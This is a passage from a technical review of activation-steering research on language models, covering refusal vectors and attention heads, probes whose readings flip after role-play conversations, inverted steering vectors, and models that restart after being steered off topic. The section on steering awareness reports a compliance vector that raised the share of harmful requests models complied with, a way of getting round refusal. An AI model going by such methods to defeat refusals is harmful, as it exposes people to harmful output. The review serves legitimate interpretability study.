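Steering for refusal therefore works mainly by changing what heads copy, and it succeeds nearly as often when they attend to the same tokens as before. The drops are not shares of a total, because changing one component also changes the input to later ones. The circuits are consistent with the freezing test. Among the most important edges for the basic vector, at most 8% led to queries or keys, while 16–32% led to values. Attention is only part of how the vector works, since half or more of these edges led to feed-forward blocks, which the study did not examine closely.

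The test shows that refusal mostly doesn't require changes in routing, though they may still happen. Steering can also affect routing through the text, since the stored attention weights came from an unsteered model reading what the steered model had already written. Once a response begins "I cannot", even an unsteered model may attend to those words and continue refusing.

### Why the same content arrives from every token

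Part of the result follows from adding the vector at every position. Ignoring normalisation, a head's output at position $i$ becomes

$$\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}(x_j+m\,d)W_{OV}=\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}x_jW_{OV}+m\,dW_{OV}$$

because the attention weights $a_{ij}$ sum to one. The last term is the same whichever tokens the head reads, so freezing the weights can't remove it. Cheng and colleagues call $dW_{OV}$ the head's steering value vector. Their full derivation includes normalisation, which changes the size of this term from one input to the next but leaves the steering value vector itself unchanged. Removing this direct contribution caused the 47-point drop in the table, almost three-quarters of the drop from freezing all the values.

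Multiplying a steering value vector by the unembedding matrix shows which tokens it favours. The top tokens for one of the trained Gemma steering vectors included "disambiguazione" and "httphttps", which have nothing to do with refusal. After one head in layer 16 transformed the vector, the top tokens included "prohibition", "forbidding" and "safety". For another head, they included "integrity" and "honesty". The researchers picked these words from lists of 20 that also contained fragments of code, so the words illustrate what the heads copy but don't measure it. One influential head worked against the others by removing concepts related to harmfulness.

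If a method steers only the tokens after the prompt, as Panickssery and colleagues' does, the last term is multiplied by the share of attention that the head gives to steered tokens. If 80% of its attention goes to examples in the prompt, the direct contribution through that head falls to a fifth. Cheng and colleagues did not test this result, which follows from the formula, but it suggests that routing matters more when the prompt is unsteered. More examples could then weaken the vector just by drawing attention away from the steered tokens.

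### Steering that depends on routing

In other settings, routing carries almost the whole effect. In *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026) steered looped transformers, which apply the same layers several times, using a trained linear map that alters the activations between loops. In one task, a 2.6-billion-parameter language model read sentences about people passing on a letter and had to say who held it after eight transfers. The unsteered model got none of 256 questions right, and the steered model got 251. Copying only the steered attention weights of 16 heads into the unsteered run gave 248 correct answers, while copying only the values gave none.

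The task probably explains much of the contrast with refusal. To follow a chain of transfers, a head must attend to the right sentence, whereas a general tendency to refuse could be useful wherever the head attends. The linear map also changes different tokens by different amounts, so its contribution depends on which tokens a head attends to.

Changing routing can have wider side effects than changing content. As *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) points out, altering the value stored for one token changes only that token's contribution to a head's output. Raising the attention to one token, however, takes attention away from all the others.

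Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, measured this problem by adding vectors to attention queries, where they can only change how much attention each token gets. The vectors were meant to make Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct put its responses in quotation marks while it looked up facts in a long text. With 16,000 tokens of context, steering reduced retrieval accuracy from 97.8% to 72.6%. The share of steered responses in quotation marks also fell as the context grew, from 88.5% at 1,000 tokens to 36.4% at 16,000. Removing the parts of the vectors that drew attention away from important tokens raised retrieval accuracy at 16,000 tokens to 88.2% and the share of responses in quotation marks to 71.6%.

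The long-context test covered one model and one formatting task, and Luo and colleagues leave residual-stream steering to future work. Their results are consistent with the freezing test because that test counted only refusals. A refusal vector could shift attention in ways that hardly affect refusal but make the model worse at finding information in its prompt.

### What frozen routing could mean for examples

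Cheng and colleagues did not vary the examples in the prompt, so any conclusion about their effect is an inference. Wang and colleagues found that context strengthens a task direction mainly by routing attention towards the clearer examples. If a steering vector leaves most of that routing intact, the attention heads will keep attending to the examples and add the vector's content to what they copy from them, so both would affect the answer.

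That would fit the additive equation for persona questionnaires, because changes in routing can stop influences from adding. It would also explain why steering can outweigh examples without eliminating their influence. But the refusal prompts contained no series of examples to counter the vector. With many examples, small changes to the attention queries could matter more.

A patching experiment could settle this. A researcher would write two versions of each persona prompt with the same questions, one with the persona's answers and one with every "Yes" and "No" swapped. If "Yes" and "No" are single tokens, the two versions line up position by position, so the researcher can exchange attention weights and values between them. Both versions would be run with and without a vector that favours the persona, using different numbers of examples.

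A researcher would first compare how much attention the examples receive with and without steering. She would then repeat the steered run with opposing examples, holding the attention weights at their unsteered values. If the vector still adds as much to the log odds of refusal, it does not need to change where the heads attend. If it adds less, and the reduction grows with the number of examples, then part of its effect comes from reducing attention to the examples.

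The next step would be to keep the steered run's attention weights but replace the values at the example positions with those from the version that supports the persona. If the model then gives the persona's answer, the values copied from the opposing examples had been counteracting the vector. Replacing the weights and keeping the values would test routing. Wu and colleagues also copied attention weights from an unrelated prompt and from other heads, and neither had any effect. The same controls would be useful here, as would repeating the experiments with the vector added only after the prompt.

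### A direction for trusting the context

Earlier work had found a direction that controls how much a model relies on its prompt. In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) gave models a passage with a false claim, such as "Paris is in England", and asked where Paris is. They instructed the model either to follow the passage or to ignore it. The model scored a point only if it answered correctly under both instructions.

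The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on this task and patched attention outputs at the last token between prompts that differed only in the instruction. Patching layers 12–16 switched the model from giving the passage's answer to giving its own, or the reverse. The passage's answer mostly entered the residual stream after layer 24, so the earlier layers seem to carry the choice of source, not the answer.

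They then trained a direction $u$, of length 1, at layer 16, so that exchanging only the activations' components along $u$ would exchange the answers. To use it for steering, they removed the instruction and set the component to a fixed number $c$:

$$\tilde h=h-(u\cdot h)\,u+c\,u$$

With $c$ = 6 for the passage and −6 for prior knowledge, the model got 83% of the pairs right, compared with 95% when it had the instruction. The same direction worked in the version that wasn't fine-tuned on the task, which got 73% right with no examples. In the base model, the direction failed without examples but did better than the written instruction with ten. Minder and colleagues found similar directions in Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Across versions of Llama, accuracy on the task tended to be higher when the two instructions placed the activations farther apart along $u$ (correlation 0.908).

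Setting a component is stronger than adding to it. Suppose one prompt gives a component of 5 along $u$ and another gives 20. Setting the component to −6 makes it −6 for both prompts. Adding −11 takes the first to −6 but leaves the second at 9, so a strong enough context can outweigh an added vector. Even after the component is set, the context may have an effect through other directions or later heads.

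*Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement* (Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2025) later found that one direction is not enough when the prompt and the model's knowledge don't conflict. The study used the same three model families and also included questions where the two sources agree or complement each other. Along a single direction, the cases overlapped, with averages near zero. Two directions, one for each source, could separate them. Setting both components reproduced the answers the models gave under explicit instructions in 83–96% of cases. The single direction therefore describes how a model chooses between conflicting answers better than how it uses context in general.

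A series of demonstrations affects a model differently from a single contradicting passage. The passage states an answer that the model can copy, and that answer competes with a single stored fact. Minder and colleagues report that their direction worked best when the passage contained the exact answer. Demonstrations usually don't state the next answer. The model has to infer a task or persona from them, and each further example adds evidence, so rejecting any single claim would not remove their influence.

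That influence may also take up more of the activation. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) identified a 73-dimensional subspace that carried most of what examples taught a model about several kinds of factual relation. As the number of examples grew, accuracy based on the rest of the activation also rose, from 39% to 58%. A direction that makes a model disregard one false statement could leave much of this information unchanged. The ten-example test on the base Llama model doesn't rule this out, because its examples taught the model the task rather than opposing the direction.

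## Steering that reverses after a role-play conversation

In the persona and refusal experiments, a vector that made a behaviour more likely in one prompt usually did the same in others, at least on average. Lampinen and colleagues found an exception in Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google. One vector made the model answer "Yes" more often, but after a conversation about the spiritual power of chakras, the same vector made it answer "No" more often to the same questions.

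Most of their work is about probes, not steering. They show that a probe for factuality can start to label true answers as false during a conversation. This does not necessarily explain the reversed steering, because the two experiments used different directions, taken from different tokens. In one conversation, the probe's labels flipped while steering kept its usual effect.

### Fitting a factuality direction

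The researchers needed yes/no questions whose true answer was "Yes" half the time. They had a language model write questions on each topic and then rewrite each one so that the opposite answer became true. They removed ambiguous questions by hand. Generic questions covered the model's identity and basic science, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum. Other questions covered the topic of a particular conversation, such as whether the model has subjective experiences.

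The researchers ran each question through the model twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and recorded the residual stream at the answer token. This shows how the model represents both answers, including the one it would not have given. They then trained a logistic regression on 90% of the generic questions to predict whether an answer was factual.

To summarise how well the probe separates true answers from false ones, they use a margin score:

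$$\text{margin}=\sum_i\big[\phi(q_i,a_i^+)-\phi(q_i,a_i^-)\big]$$

Here $\phi$ is the probe's log odds that an answer is factual, $a_i^+$ is the true answer to question $q_i$, and $a_i^-$ is the false one. The following numbers are invented.

| Question | True answer, empty prompt | False answer, empty prompt | True answer, after conversation | False answer, after conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
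| 1 | 3 | −2 | −1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

With an empty prompt, the differences are 5 and 3, so the margin is 8. After the conversation, they are −3 and −1, so the margin is −4 and the probe scores the false answers as more factual than the true ones.

The margin can turn negative only if the conversation moves the activations for true and false answers differently. Moving every activation by the same vector would add the same amount to all the log odds, and that amount cancels in the subtraction. If the conversation had lowered all four empty-prompt values by 4, the probe would classify every answer as non-factual, but the margin would still be 8.

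### Opposite day

The first test used a short prompt in which a user announces that it is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The scripted reply plays along by denying that it is opposite day. Two examples of flipped answers follow: all the Fortune 500 companies are in Antarctica, and the Earth is larger than the sun.

Gemma's accuracy on general factual questions fell from 99.0% to 11.8%. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so the model had learned the rule and was applying it to most of the questions. Personas took far more examples to learn, but the persona prompts didn't state a rule.

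The probe's readings changed along with the model's behaviour. The instruction alone greatly reduced the separation between true and false answers, and after the two examples the probe placed the false answers on the "factual" side. An ethics direction fitted in the same way also flipped. Qwen3 14B, from a different model family, showed the same pattern with more noise.

One possible explanation is that the probe had learned to recognise the answer the model is supposed to give, which is normally the true one, rather than factuality itself. To rule this out, the researchers added opposite-day versions of the generic questions to the training set, so the probe had to pick out true answers whether or not the prompt called for them. They used this stricter probe in the conversations that followed, though it could still have learned some other property that accompanies truth in both kinds of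 training prompt.

### Conversations about consciousness and chakras

The first conversation, part of a published exchange between a person and another model, is about whether the model is conscious. In the second, a role play, the model starts by describing the power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god. The researchers put both scripts into Gemma's context as though Gemma had written them, then asked their questions. The table gives Gemma's accuracy.

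| Questions | Empty prompt | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Model identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not reported | not reported | 0% |

The conversations changed the answers on their own topics and had little effect on general facts. The chakras conversation also lowered accuracy on the model's identity, perhaps because the model had just been calling itself a god. Answering "Yes" to everything would have scored 50%, but the model scored 0%, which means it said "No" wherever "Yes" was true and "Yes" wherever "No" was true. The question sets may have been small, though, since 22 questions on consciousness and 18 on chakras would be enough to produce these percentages.

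The stricter probe's margin also stayed positive for generic questions and became negative for questions about the topic. The generic questions were stable partly because the researchers looked for a layer where the probe still worked on them inside these conversations. But the same ordering appeared at every layer they examined from roughly a third of the way through the model, where it began to represent factuality reliably.

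In the consciousness conversation, the probe reversed the order of true and false answers and also scored all answers as somewhat less factual than before. What counts as factual is debatable for these questions, since the researchers treated a denial of subjective experience as the true answer. They included the chakras conversation partly because its answers are less open to dispute.

The representations changed in a similar way when Gemma wrote its own replies in the consciousness conversation instead of reading someone else's words. The researchers changed the user's messages only where Gemma's replies required it. The effect also appeared with Contrast-Consistent Search, which, unlike logistic regression, looks for a truth-like direction without using labels. The directions it found usually worked in an empty prompt, but after a conversation they often did worse than chance on questions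 about the conversation's topic, and sometimes on generic questions too.

The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model changed in the same way but somewhat less, and the 4-billion-parameter model hardly changed. The smallest model may have been worse at using its context, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of scale.

### Roles, stories and corrections

Lampinen and colleagues think the model's representations adapt to the role it is playing. In their view, a model that has been playing a believer in chakras represents answers according to what that character would say, but its knowledge of the subject has not changed.

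The best evidence for the role-play account comes from a scripted debate between two language models, both played by Gemma, about whether they are conscious. The margin for questions about consciousness swung back and forth depending on which side Gemma was speaking for. If each turn were simply another piece of evidence, the two sides would largely cancel and later turns would matter less and less, as later examples do in the additive equation for personas. A Bayesian could reply that the model is inferring who is speaking now, but this nearly restates the role-play account.

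Stories changed the representations much less than the conversations did. A science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun had almost no effect. A story about a language model with the tested model's name becoming conscious had a larger one. The researchers attribute the difference between stories and conversations to stories being openly fictional, whereas in a conversation the model appears to have made the claims itself. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because each story was a single reply while the conversations built up over several turns.

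The researchers also added one exchange to the end of the chakras conversation. The user tells the model that it has been undergoing evaluation and asks it to report any problems with its answers, and the scripted reply criticises them. The margin for questions about chakras moved considerably back towards the true answers but did not become positive. The margin for generic questions unexpectedly fell, although accuracy on them stayed at 94.8%. The researchers suggest that criticising its own answers may make the model less confident about later ones, but they didn't test this.

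### How far context reorganises representations

These results don't show that the flipped representations caused the wrong answers. The probe reads activations at a token where the answer is already fixed, so changing those activations could not change the answer. The flip might be a by-product of whatever caused the wrong answers.

The same doubt arose over an earlier and more orderly example. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, placed common words such as "apple" and "bird" at random on a grid and gave Llama-3.1-8B a long walk across it, in which each word was a neighbour of the last. The model had to predict a valid next word. To measure whether its activations reflected the grid, they added up the squared distances between neighbours:

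$$E=\sum_{i,j}A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i-h_j\rVert^2$$

where $h_i$ is the average activation for word $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is 1 if words $i$ and $j$ are neighbours and 0 otherwise. This quantity fell as the walk grew longer and reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. By then, a plot of the activations along the two directions in which they varied most looked like the grid.

In-context examples did not always replace existing meanings. When Park and colleagues arranged the days of the week in a scrambled ring, the two leading directions kept the normal order and the scrambled order appeared in the third and fourth. The model still learned to follow the scrambled ring. A vector fitted on ordinary text could therefore point along the old structure, which is still the most prominent, while the model's answers depend on the new one.

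A preliminary experiment suggested that the geometry has some effect on behaviour. The researchers shifted the current word's activation along the leading directions to match another word's position. On the ring, with three directions, the model's top prediction was then a neighbour of the other word 77% of the time, compared with 20% without the change. On the grid, the figures were 68% and 17%.

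*In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* (2026) offers a simpler explanation. In a random walk, any word that followed "apple" earlier can follow it again, so the model can succeed by copying. Switching off the 32 strongest induction heads reduced accuracy on the grid from about 90% to 40% but left the grid visible in the activations. Switching off 32 heads that attend to the previous token reduced accuracy to about 30% and disrupted the grid, while switching off 32 random heads left accuracy at around 85%. Previous-token heads mix each word's activation with that of the word before it, which in this task is always a neighbour. Applying one round of this mixing to random vectors produced a grid.

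The mixing account doesn't explain why the grid takes so long to appear in the real model, since these heads are active from the start. It can probably explain the result of moving the activations. Those directions also identify the current word, so changing them might just make the model look up what followed a different word. Either way, a striking change in geometry is weak evidence about how a model reaches its answers. Copying explains the chakras conversation less completely, because the model applied the role to yes/no questions that called for different answers.

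Context affects activations in ordinary text too. In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) found that the activations of the preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance in the current token's activation. Any 500 vectors would account for some of the variance, because they span a sizeable part of a space with a few thousand dimensions. But the correlations changed with position in the text, and the activations occupied steadily more dimensions. Both findings conflict with the assumptions behind standard sparse autoencoders, which treat the concepts at each token as independent of those at other tokens.

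Lubana and colleagues therefore trained a tool that splits each activation into a part predictable from earlier tokens and a new part. In chat transcripts, the predictable part clearly separated the user's tokens from the assistant's, while the new part and ordinary sparse autoencoders separated them poorly. The predictable part could plausibly store a role, since a role builds up over many tokens and lasts for many more. There is less evidence that the model uses this part. On a grid task like Park and colleagues', editing it changed predictions as expected for only four of nine words.

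### Steering towards "Yes"

To test whether changing a representation changes the answer, Lampinen and colleagues had to intervene earlier, so they fitted new regressions at the token just before the answer. They used the generic questions in empty and opposite-day prompts to predict whether the answer is "Yes", meaning that the claim in the question is true. They then steered along the resulting directions while the model answered the questions about consciousness and chakras, with and without the matching conversation in its context.

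In an empty context, steering had roughly the intended effect and made the model more inclined to answer "Yes" to everything. After the chakras conversation, it made the model more inclined to answer "No". After the consciousness conversation, it still pushed the model in the original direction.

Steering vectors can have the opposite of the intended effect on individual inputs, even in short prompts. But here the questions were the same in both contexts and the average effect changed direction, so the conversation must have caused the reversal.

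The probe's margin became negative in both conversations, but steering reversed in only one, so a flipped probe doesn't predict reversed steering. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the probing and steering experiments used different directions at different tokens. Lampinen and colleagues say that the steering experiment does not directly test the representations they probed, and they do not claim to have found the mechanism behind either change.

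### What could reverse the effect

The result conflicts with any account in which steering adds a constant to the log odds. Suppose steering raises the log odds of "Yes" from −0.5 to 1 in an empty prompt. On such an account, steering should still add 1.5 after a conversation, whatever the new starting point. If it instead lowers the log odds from 0.5 to −1, its effect is −1.5, and no single constant fits both cases. An interaction term could describe the change without explaining it. The result doesn't overturn the additive fit for personas, where the examples and the vector concerned the same behaviour, but that fit can't be assumed to hold for other kinds of context.

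Saturation can't easily explain the reversal. When a model is already almost certain of its answer, steering has little visible effect, but the effect doesn't change sign. Very strong steering could produce an apparent reversal by overriding the prompt and pulling the rate of "Yes" answers in every context towards the same value, which would raise low rates and lower high ones. But a model that gets every question in a balanced set wrong says "Yes" to half of them, so steering would lower that rate only if the common value were below 50%. That is hard to reconcile with a vector that biases the model towards "Yes" in an empty prompt. Repeating the experiment at several strengths would show whether the reversal is real, since a real one should already be visible when steering is weak.

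That leaves the later layers, where the context can change how the model uses the steered activation, as it did in the toy probe. But this doesn't explain why a conversation about chakras would have that effect and one about consciousness would not.

A change of role does not by itself explain why steering reversed. Someone who sincerely believes in chakras still says "Yes" to claims they consider true. If the vector makes a claim seem true, it should make the believer say "Yes" more often, just as it does for the ordinary assistant. The role-play account explains the probe's flip better than it explains the steering reversal. The account also fits the consciousness conversation, where the model's view of the topic changed and steering kept its usual effect.

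The reversal makes more sense if the vector represents something like "this claim agrees with established science" rather than truth in general. The regression could have learned this because the generic questions are mostly about basic science. Agreement with established science would lead the ordinary assistant to say "Yes" but a character who rejects the scientific view of chakras to say "No", so the vector would have opposite effects in the two roles while still representing the same thing. Questions about consciousness have less to do with established science, which might be why steering did not reverse there. This explanation is speculative, but it fits the score of 0%, which means the character answered against the accepted view every time.

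Steering the model on generic questions after the chakras conversation could test this explanation. The model still answers 95% of those questions correctly, so the character evidently accepts ordinary science outside its own subject. If the explanation is right, the vector should still produce "Yes" on them. If steering reversed there too, the conversation would have changed the vector's effect more generally. Steering under the opposite-day prompt would be another test, because the model has learned the accepted answer but is supposed to contradict it.

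### Vectors that detect a concept but suppress it

A vector can also have the opposite of its expected effect without any conversation. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) made difference-of-means vectors, as in CAA, from the outputs of individual attention heads. Some of these vectors were very good at detecting a concept, yet adding them made the concept less likely to appear in the output. In Qwen 2.5 14B, one vector for wealth-seeking ranked a text that showed the concept above one that didn't 97% of the time, but adding it more strongly made the model favour wealth-seeking answers less.

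Inverted vectors appeared for all five concepts tested in each of three models. The inverted effect was consistent across inputs on average, so reversing the vector's sign corrected it. The three examples for each combination of model and concept were selected, so they don't show how common inversion is.

This can't be the whole explanation for the chakras result. An inverted vector has the wrong sign from the start, whereas Lampinen and colleagues' vector worked as intended in an empty prompt and its effect changed later. But the finding makes a change of sign less puzzling, because it shows that components further along in the model can reverse the effect of even a very good detector.

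Torop and colleagues also devised a way to observe those components. They steer one head and look at later heads that detect the same concept. For each later head, with output $a$ and concept vector $\mu$, they calculate

$$\kappa_m=\frac{\text{average change in } a\cdot\mu \text{ caused by steering at strength } m}{\text{standard deviation of } a\cdot\mu \text{ without steering}}$$

They then measure the slope of $\kappa_m$ against $m$ for each of the later heads and average the slopes. If three heads have slopes of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, the average is 0.4, which means that the later heads register more of the concept as steering increases. A negative average means that the heads register less of it, as though the concept were absent.

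Across 90 vectors, half of them inverted, the sign of this score correctly indicated whether a vector was inverted 81% of the time. Using it to decide which vectors to reverse improved a standard steering method in 27 of 30 experiments. The researchers think the score indicates inversion but does not cause it.

The score needs no generated text, and they measured it at the last token of the question, around where Lampinen and colleagues steered. Someone could therefore adapt it to Lampinen and colleagues' vector and calculate it for the same questions before and after the chakras conversation. They would have to fit the concept vectors for the later heads separately in each context, because the conversation might have flipped those too. If the score became negative after the conversation, the reversal would already have happened by the time the vector's effect reached those heads. If it stayed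 positive, the heads would still represent the claim as true, and the reversal would have to occur where the model turns that representation into "Yes" or "No".

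## Models that recover from steering while they write

In the chakras conversation, all the context was in place before Gemma began to answer. When Llama-3.3-70B recovered from steering towards an irrelevant topic, the context that could work against the vector also included what the model had just written. McKenzie and colleagues tested how much of the recovery this text explains.

### Steering with sparse autoencoder latents

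The vectors came from sparse autoencoders instead of pairs of contrasting prompts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few of them at a time:

$$h\approx c+\sum_k f_k(h)\,d_k$$

Here $d_k$ is a direction in the dictionary, $f_k(h)$ is how active it is (zero for most $k$), and $c$ is a constant. Each dictionary entry is called a latent. The autoencoders for the Gemma models had about 16,000 or 131,000 latents. Because so few are active at once, researchers can often label a latent, for example as "culinary terms", though automatically written labels can be inaccurate.

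Steering towards latent $k$ uses $d_k$ as the steering vector. Ablating the latent subtracts its current contribution, leaving $h-f_k(h)\,d_k$. Suppose a toy autoencoder has latents for cooking, sport and music with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and $c$ is zero. The activation (0.6, 1.8) is one unit of sport plus one of music. Steering towards cooking with $m$ = 4 gives (4.6, 1.8), while ablating music gives (0, 1).

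McKenzie and colleagues kept the vector active at every token, which matters because the effect of steering at a single token fades quickly. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) reports that changing the activation at one token had little effect on the model's internal state at the next.

### Pushing an answer off topic

The researchers tested Llama-3.3-70B, Llama-3.1-8B and three Gemma 2 models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. They used 38 questions about practical skills and basic maths, such as how to fold a fitted sheet or solve a quadratic equation. For each question, they excluded the latents that were most active in normal answers, so that the steering would be irrelevant to the question. Where labels were available, they also excluded the more abstract latents.

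The researchers set the steering strength separately for each latent, aiming for an average score of 30 out of 100 on the model's first attempt. This was meant to avoid steering too weakly, or so strongly that the model wrote gibberish. Unsteered answers averaged about 91.

Claude 4.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, judged the responses. It counted a new attempt only where the response contained an explicit phrase such as "let me try again". It then scored each attempt on how well the attempt answered the question and avoided the steering topic. A response counted as a recovery if it contained more than one attempt and the last scored higher than the first. Pairs of judge models agreed 90–96% of the time on whether a response contained more than one attempt.

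In one response, Llama-3.3-70B was explaining how to calculate a probability while a vector pushed it towards body positions. It wrote about standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and started again. The judge gave the first attempt a score of 0 and the second 75. The second attempt still included a stray reference to Snell's law, which describes how light bends, so the vector still had some influence.

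Llama-3.3-70B made more than one attempt in 7.4% of 4,877 responses, and about half of these counted as recoveries, or 3.8% of all responses. In each of the other models, at most 1.2% of responses had more than one attempt and fewer than 1% were recoveries. Without steering, none of the models restarted in 7,892 responses. The restarts don't depend on sparse autoencoders, since vectors made from Wikipedia article titles gave a recovery rate of 3.6% in a smaller test.

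These rates exclude any recovery that isn't explicitly mentioned in the response. McKenzie and colleagues tried a second judge to detect gradual returns to the topic, but its scores averaged 8.2 out of 10 on responses that a person rated 3.3, so they didn't rely on it.

The comparison can't establish that larger models resist steering better, because the researchers steered the 70-billion-parameter model 41% of the way through its layers and the others at 48–62%. They suggest that an earlier vector leaves more layers in which to correct it. Other evidence is also mixed. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) tested how strongly latents related to refusal must be steered before a model's behaviour changes by a set amount. At layer 20, 12 of 100 latents in the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 failed to produce that change at any strength tested, compared with 2 of 75 in the 9-billion-parameter model. But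 layer 20 is much nearer the end of the smaller model, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size either.

### Removing 26 latents

To look for causes inside Llama-3.3-70B, McKenzie and colleagues shuffled its unsteered answers so that each followed the wrong question. They picked out 26 latents whose activity differed between the correct and mismatched pairs, then ablated them while steering the model. As a control, they ablated random sets of 26 latents that were active about as often and as strongly.

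| Condition | Responses | First-attempt score | Several attempts | Recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering only | 4,877 | 26.3 | 7.4% | 3.8% |
| 26 selected latents ablated | 4,875 | 27.4 | 5.5% | 2.8% |
| 26 random latents ablated | 14,450 | 27.1 | 7.9% | 4.2% |

Ablating the selected latents reduced repeated attempts by 25%, while ablating random ones slightly increased them. First attempts were about equally good in all three conditions, so the ablation did not work by weakening the steering. The selected latents therefore seem to contribute to repeated attempts, but three-quarters of these attempts still happened without them.

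Eight of the 26 latents were more active when the answer matched the question, so the set is not a simple error detector. On 20 new questions, ablating those eight reduced recoveries at least as much as ablating the other 18. McKenzie and colleagues say they did not expect this and do not claim to have found a monitoring circuit. The test was also small. Ablating all 26 latents lowered the recovery rate from 5.0% to 3.8%, a difference of about three responses out of roughly 240.

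### How much the text explains

A steered model might restart because it has read its own off-topic text, or because something inside it registers the vector. McKenzie and colleagues separated these possibilities by taking the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered, off-topic answers and making them the start of an answer by the same model without steering. The unsteered model then restarted in 7.0–13.5% of cases, depending on the length of the passage. With steering on, the model restarted in only 2–3% of responses to the same questions. (This is below the earlier 7.4% because the test needed long off-topic passages, which ruled out questions where the model had restarted early.)

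So off-topic text is enough to cause a restart, and the vector makes restarts less likely and less successful. About 95% of the unsteered model's restarts led to a better answer, compared with about 50% under steering. The 26 latents fit this account, because the researchers found them using mismatched text without steering. In responses that recovered, these latents were 4.4 times as active during the off-topic part as in ordinary answers, though that could simply be their reaction to the text.

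The vector still acts on the model after the restart, so staying on topic needs a separate explanation. One possibility is that recent on-topic words make further on-topic words more likely, much as each new example adds to the evidence for a persona. To measure this effect, the researchers compared the text after the restart in 447 recoveries with two other kinds of steered text. One had nothing before it. The other continued an on-topic passage of the same length as the text after the restart, which the model had written without steering.

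| Steered text that the judge scored | Average score |
|---|---|
| Answer with nothing before it | 8.7 |
| Continuation of an unsteered on-topic passage | 30.4 |
| The model's own text after a restart | 54.5 |

The on-topic passage raised the score by about 22 points, compared with about 46 for the model's own restart. By this measure, ordinary continuation accounts for roughly half of the improvement. McKenzie and colleagues offer three possible explanations for the rest. The model's own correction may be a more effective context than a generic on-topic passage, perhaps because it also rejects what came before. Restarting may activate other internal mechanisms. Or the model may use the vector as information about what to suppress.

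Some of the extra 24 points may simply come from comparing selected successes with an ordinary sample. The 447 episodes were all successful recoveries, so the judge had already scored the text after each restart higher than the first attempt, while the continuations of the unsteered passages were not selected by score. A fairer test would cut each response off just after the model writes that it is starting over, generate many steered continuations from that point and score all of them, including those that drift off topic again.

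Instructions affected restarts more than ablating the latents did. Prompting Llama-3.3-70B to stop and get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic raised the share of responses with several attempts from 7.4% to 31.7%, and recoveries from 3.8% to 14.8%. First attempts hardly improved, so the instruction mostly helped after the answer had gone wrong.

Training was less effective. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on answers that go off topic, admit the mistake and start again, scoring it only on the text from the admission onwards. With more of these examples in the training data, the model restarted more often, but the share of restarts that improved the answer stayed about the same. They did not try training with a steering vector active, which might teach the model to return to the topic as well as announce a correction.

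### Training models to detect steering

If reading off-topic text triggers the restarts, a model could recover without detecting the vector, though some models can occasionally detect one. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes noticed a concept that researchers had added to its activations. Random vectors had to be longer than concept vectors for the model to notice them.

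Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, fine-tuned seven open models to report whether someone had added a steering vector and which concept it represented. They trained on CAA vectors for 500 concepts, added about two-thirds of the way through the layers at the last token of the prompt. On 121 new concepts, the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of the vectors and named 71.2% of the concepts, with no false alarms. Llama 3 8B detected only 43.3% of the vectors. The Gemma model that Rivera and Africa examined most closely missed nearly all vectors that pointed in very different directions from CAA vectors, so the training didn't produce a general ability to detect unusual activations.

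Text could also interfere with detection. When the system prompt discussed a different concept from the one in the vector, the Gemma model named the right concept only 70% of the time.

Detection didn't make the models harder to steer. In the factual test, Rivera and Africa steered five models towards a particular wrong answer on each of 150 questions. On average across six steering strengths, each trained model gave that answer 4 to 25 percentage points more often than its original.

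This doesn't mean that detecting a vector makes a model more vulnerable to it. At high steering strengths, the original models often produced gibberish, which didn't count as the targeted wrong answer. At the highest strength, 55% of the original Qwen 2.5 32B's answers were incoherent, so it looked more resistant than it was. The training also damaged some models. Accuracy on school maths problems fell from 82.8% to 13.0% in Gemma 2 9B, the model with the largest increase in wrong answers.

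The safety test used 100 harmful requests and a vector that encourages compliance, on Qwen 2.5 32B only. Without steering, the trained model complied with 23% of the requests and the original with 1%. At the highest steering strength, the trained model complied with 55% and the original with 19%. Steering therefore added 32 percentage points for the trained model and 18 for the original, but in log odds the increase was larger for the original, at about 3.1 compared with 1.4. The 3.1 estimate is rough because the 1% is a single response. Still, most of the harm seems to come from training that made the model more compliant in general, without making the vector more powerful.

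Rivera and Africa also blame the fine-tuning, which can weaken a model's tendency to refuse even when the training has a harmless purpose. Another cause may be the tension between introspection and refusal that *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) describes in many current models. In their forum post on *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa say they don't expect the gaps to persist in a sufficiently advanced model.

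Their analysis of Gemma suggests why detection alone doesn't help. In the later layers, the vector's effect turns towards a direction that all the concepts share, and the model converts this into a report that it has detected something. Nothing in that process subtracts the vector while the model computes its answer. But a written report would become part of the context, as a restart does, so it might help the model resist. Having the model report any vector before it answers would test this.

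### Protection against steering, or interference with it

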